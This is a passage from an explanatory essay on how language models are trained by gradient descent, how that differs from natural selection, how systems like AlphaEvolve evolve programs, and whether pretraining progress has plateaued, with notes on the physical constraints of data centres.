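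Training data may matter more than architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public data and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes, including changes in architecture, cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used less than a millionth of the computing used to train a leading model, so the proportions may differ at that scale.

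Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a form of local search. One step for a language model goes as follows:

1. The model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate".
2. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. If *p* is 25 per cent, the loss is 1.39. If *p* is 100 per cent, the loss is 0.
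3. A calculation called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.
4. Every weight then moves a little way against its slope: new weight = old weight − *η* × slope, where *η* sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, with a weight of 0 for "chocolate" and 1.1 for "rain". A word's probability is *e* to the power of its weight, divided by the sum of these powers for both words, so "chocolate" gets 25 per cent. The slopes of the loss are −0.75 and +0.75. With *η* = 0.1, the weights become 0.075 and 1.025, the probability of "chocolate" rises to 28 per cent, and the loss falls to 1.28. Real training averages the slopes over a large batch of text before each step.

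### Why gradient descent rarely gets badly stuck

Gradient descent resembles an adaptive walk, except that it goes downhill. On a landscape with two dimensions, it could easily get stuck in a shallow hollow far above the lowest valley. A large model's landscape has billions of dimensions, and a flat point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss curves downwards in even one, the point is a saddle, and a small disturbance lets the descent continue.

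If each direction independently had an equal chance of curving up or down, a quarter of the flat points in a model with two weights would be minima, but only about one in 10³⁰ in a model with a hundred. The directions in a real network are not independent. In the random landscapes that theorists have studied, nearly all flat points with a high loss are saddles, and minima tend to have a loss close to the lowest possible. Results were similar for fitness peaks with many neighbours.

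Large networks also have many equally good solutions. If two units in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the output stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements.

The number of steps also doesn't have to grow exponentially, as it can for adaptive walks. Let *D* be the most the loss could fall, and suppose the slope changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. With a suitable step size, gradient descent needs at most 2*LD*/*ε*² steps to reach a point where the slope is at most *ε*, whatever the number of weights. But *L* can be very large in a real network, and that point may be a saddle or a poor minimum.

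Gradient descent can still miss good solutions, especially when the slope doesn't indicate where they lie. Suppose a network sees 60 random binary digits and has to learn whether the number of ones among 30 secretly chosen positions is odd or even. The slopes are almost the same whichever positions were chosen, so small steps hardly ever find the rule, although a short program can express it. Gradient descent also cannot change the architecture or correct a badly chosen objective. Hooker mentions that training a network on new data can also erase skills it learned earlier.

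### How training differs from natural selection

Selection gets very little information from each animal, because the number of offspring is one figure for the whole genome, and luck affects it too. Backpropagation computes a separate slope for every weight, and takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction. For a model with a billion weights, testing them one at a time would take a billion predictions.

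In Fisher's geometric model, a random step in a billion dimensions typically makes only about 1/32,000 as much progress as a step of the same size straight towards the target. A gradient step instead goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, though this may not lead to the best solution.

Training also differs in how its results pass from one model to the next:

| | Animals | Neural networks |
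|---|---|---|
| What an individual learns | Mostly dies with it | Stays in the weights |
| Copying | Genes only, with mutation and, in sexual species, reshuffling | An exact copy of the whole trained model |
| Reuse | Old genes and organs take on new roles | Developers train a copy for a new task and keep the original |
| Starting again | Every ancestor had to survive | Developers can discard the weights and train a new architecture |

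Engineers can get around entrenchment by starting again. A language model depends throughout on its tokeniser, the rule that divides text into tokens, so changing the tokeniser of a finished model would disrupt much of what the model had learned. But a developer can choose a different tokeniser for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4o has a different tokeniser from GPT-4. Developers can also train a new architecture on an old model's answers, which keeps some of what the old model learned.

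### Programs that evolve in large steps

Gradient descent cannot replace one algorithm with another, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. A user supplies a simple program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any program and scores the result.
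2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions. It can change any part of a program hundreds of lines long.
3. The evaluator scores the new programs.
4. The best ones become the starting material for the next round.

Some versions of the system keep groups of programs on separate "islands" to preserve variety, much as Wright imagined for animals. Random changes as large as the language model's would nearly always break a program, as Fisher's model would predict, but the language model has learned from human code which changes tend to make sense.

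A search can also avoid local optima by changing the program that produces an answer instead of the answer itself. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without making any triangles or loops of four. A search that changes one link at a time can get stuck at an irregular arrangement. A short program can produce the best arrangement, while many irregular ones probably need longer programs, so a search among programs is less likely to get stuck on an irregular one. For harder problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each search for an answer within a time limit.

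Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but sometimes did poorly when the score did not rise gradually towards the answer. Runs that used only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, perhaps because it added variety.

In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of search with gradient descent to lower the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows with *n*. The best known method needed about *n*^2.371339 operations for very large matrices. Finding a better exponent meant adjusting 7 million numbers, up from 25,000 in earlier work. Gradient descent lowered the exponent by 0.000097,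 about 60 per cent of the total gain. AlphaEvolve added the rest by rewriting the optimisation algorithm, which gradient descent could not do for itself, and brought the exponent to 2.371177. The gain is of theoretical interest only. Even for matrices with a million rows, the new exponent corresponds to about 0.2 per cent less work, and nobody uses methods of this kind in practice because their overheads are so large.

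Such systems can make large changes but underuse them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The best program at the end typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the effort went into programs that did not lead to it.

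The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. So the later rounds of evolution had mostly done what ordinary tuning could do faster. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, and stronger language models may waste less effort.

### Have present designs reached a plateau?

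In 2020 Hooker saw signs of diminishing returns from larger networks. Nearly doubling the number of weights in one image network had raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Hooker compared pursuing human-like intelligence this way to building a ladder to the moon. Larger models have since improved greatly, but a similar argument later arose about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

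*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's figures for the average loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

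Pretraining looked like a plateau for a while. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. But models kept improving through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning. Developers had found a way to improve models that the loss did not measure, as a population can find a way up a fitness landscape along a dimension that the drawing leaves out.

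The sharp fall in loss during 2026 may not continue at the same rate. *gw's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous writer gw (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and accumulated computing power at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test data set is small. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a falling curve for Anthropic's models too, which supports continued progress in pretraining, though not necessarily a sevenfold acceleration.

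Broader capability indices do not show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues in a November 2026 comment that progress doubled in speed only once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. If so, each company may have had a single boost from reinforcement learning.

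Success on tests can also exaggerate practical ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolations from tests gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. This gap is a reason to doubt some forecasts but not evidence of a plateau, since the tasks in OpenAI's data were still getting longer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research and that a shortage of computing for experiments has not held it back, though such a shortage could still come.

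Current AI designs are still improving, but that does not show that they are the best available. An evolving population can likewise spend a long time climbing the lower of two fitness peaks. As with nuclear reactors, nobody has developed a fundamentally different design on a comparable scale.

### Old constraints in new forms

Many of the brain's constraints do not apply to a computer. It does not have to grow from an embryo, fit through a birth canal or run on the energy one body can get from food, and its signals travel through metal or glass fibre rather than nerve fibres.

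Communication is still a constraint. A signal in glass fibre takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a data centre 100 metres long, during which a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second completes about 1,000 cycles. A signal in a thin myelinated axon crosses the brain in 25 milliseconds, enough time for a neuron to fire about five times at its maximum rate. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre therefore has much longer delays than the brain. Engineers keep most of the communication local, as is also the case in larger brains.

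Moving data also takes energy. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a chip's external memory took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying two numbers. A brain avoids most of this movement because it stores much of what it has learned in the synapses that do the processing. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. One of Nvidia's 2025 racks, with 72 GPUs, uses about 120 kilowatts, as much as 6,000 brains, and needs liquid cooling.

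Training on human data may also pass on some of the limits of human minds. A language model learns people's common mistakes along with their knowledge, including typos from hitting neighbouring keys on a QWERTY keyboard. Most language models also write one token at a time and reason in sentences, a format that suits people, who speak one word at a time. It is uncertain whether this makes the models' thinking worse, since working through a problem in steps helps both people and models.

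Go provides the clearest evidence that human examples can hold a system back. In 2017 DeepMind trained one network to imitate expert players and another, AlphaGo Zero, only through games against itself. The first network predicted experts' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero played much better. It could learn this way because a computer can tell who has won a game of Go, but most of what people write about has no such simple test.
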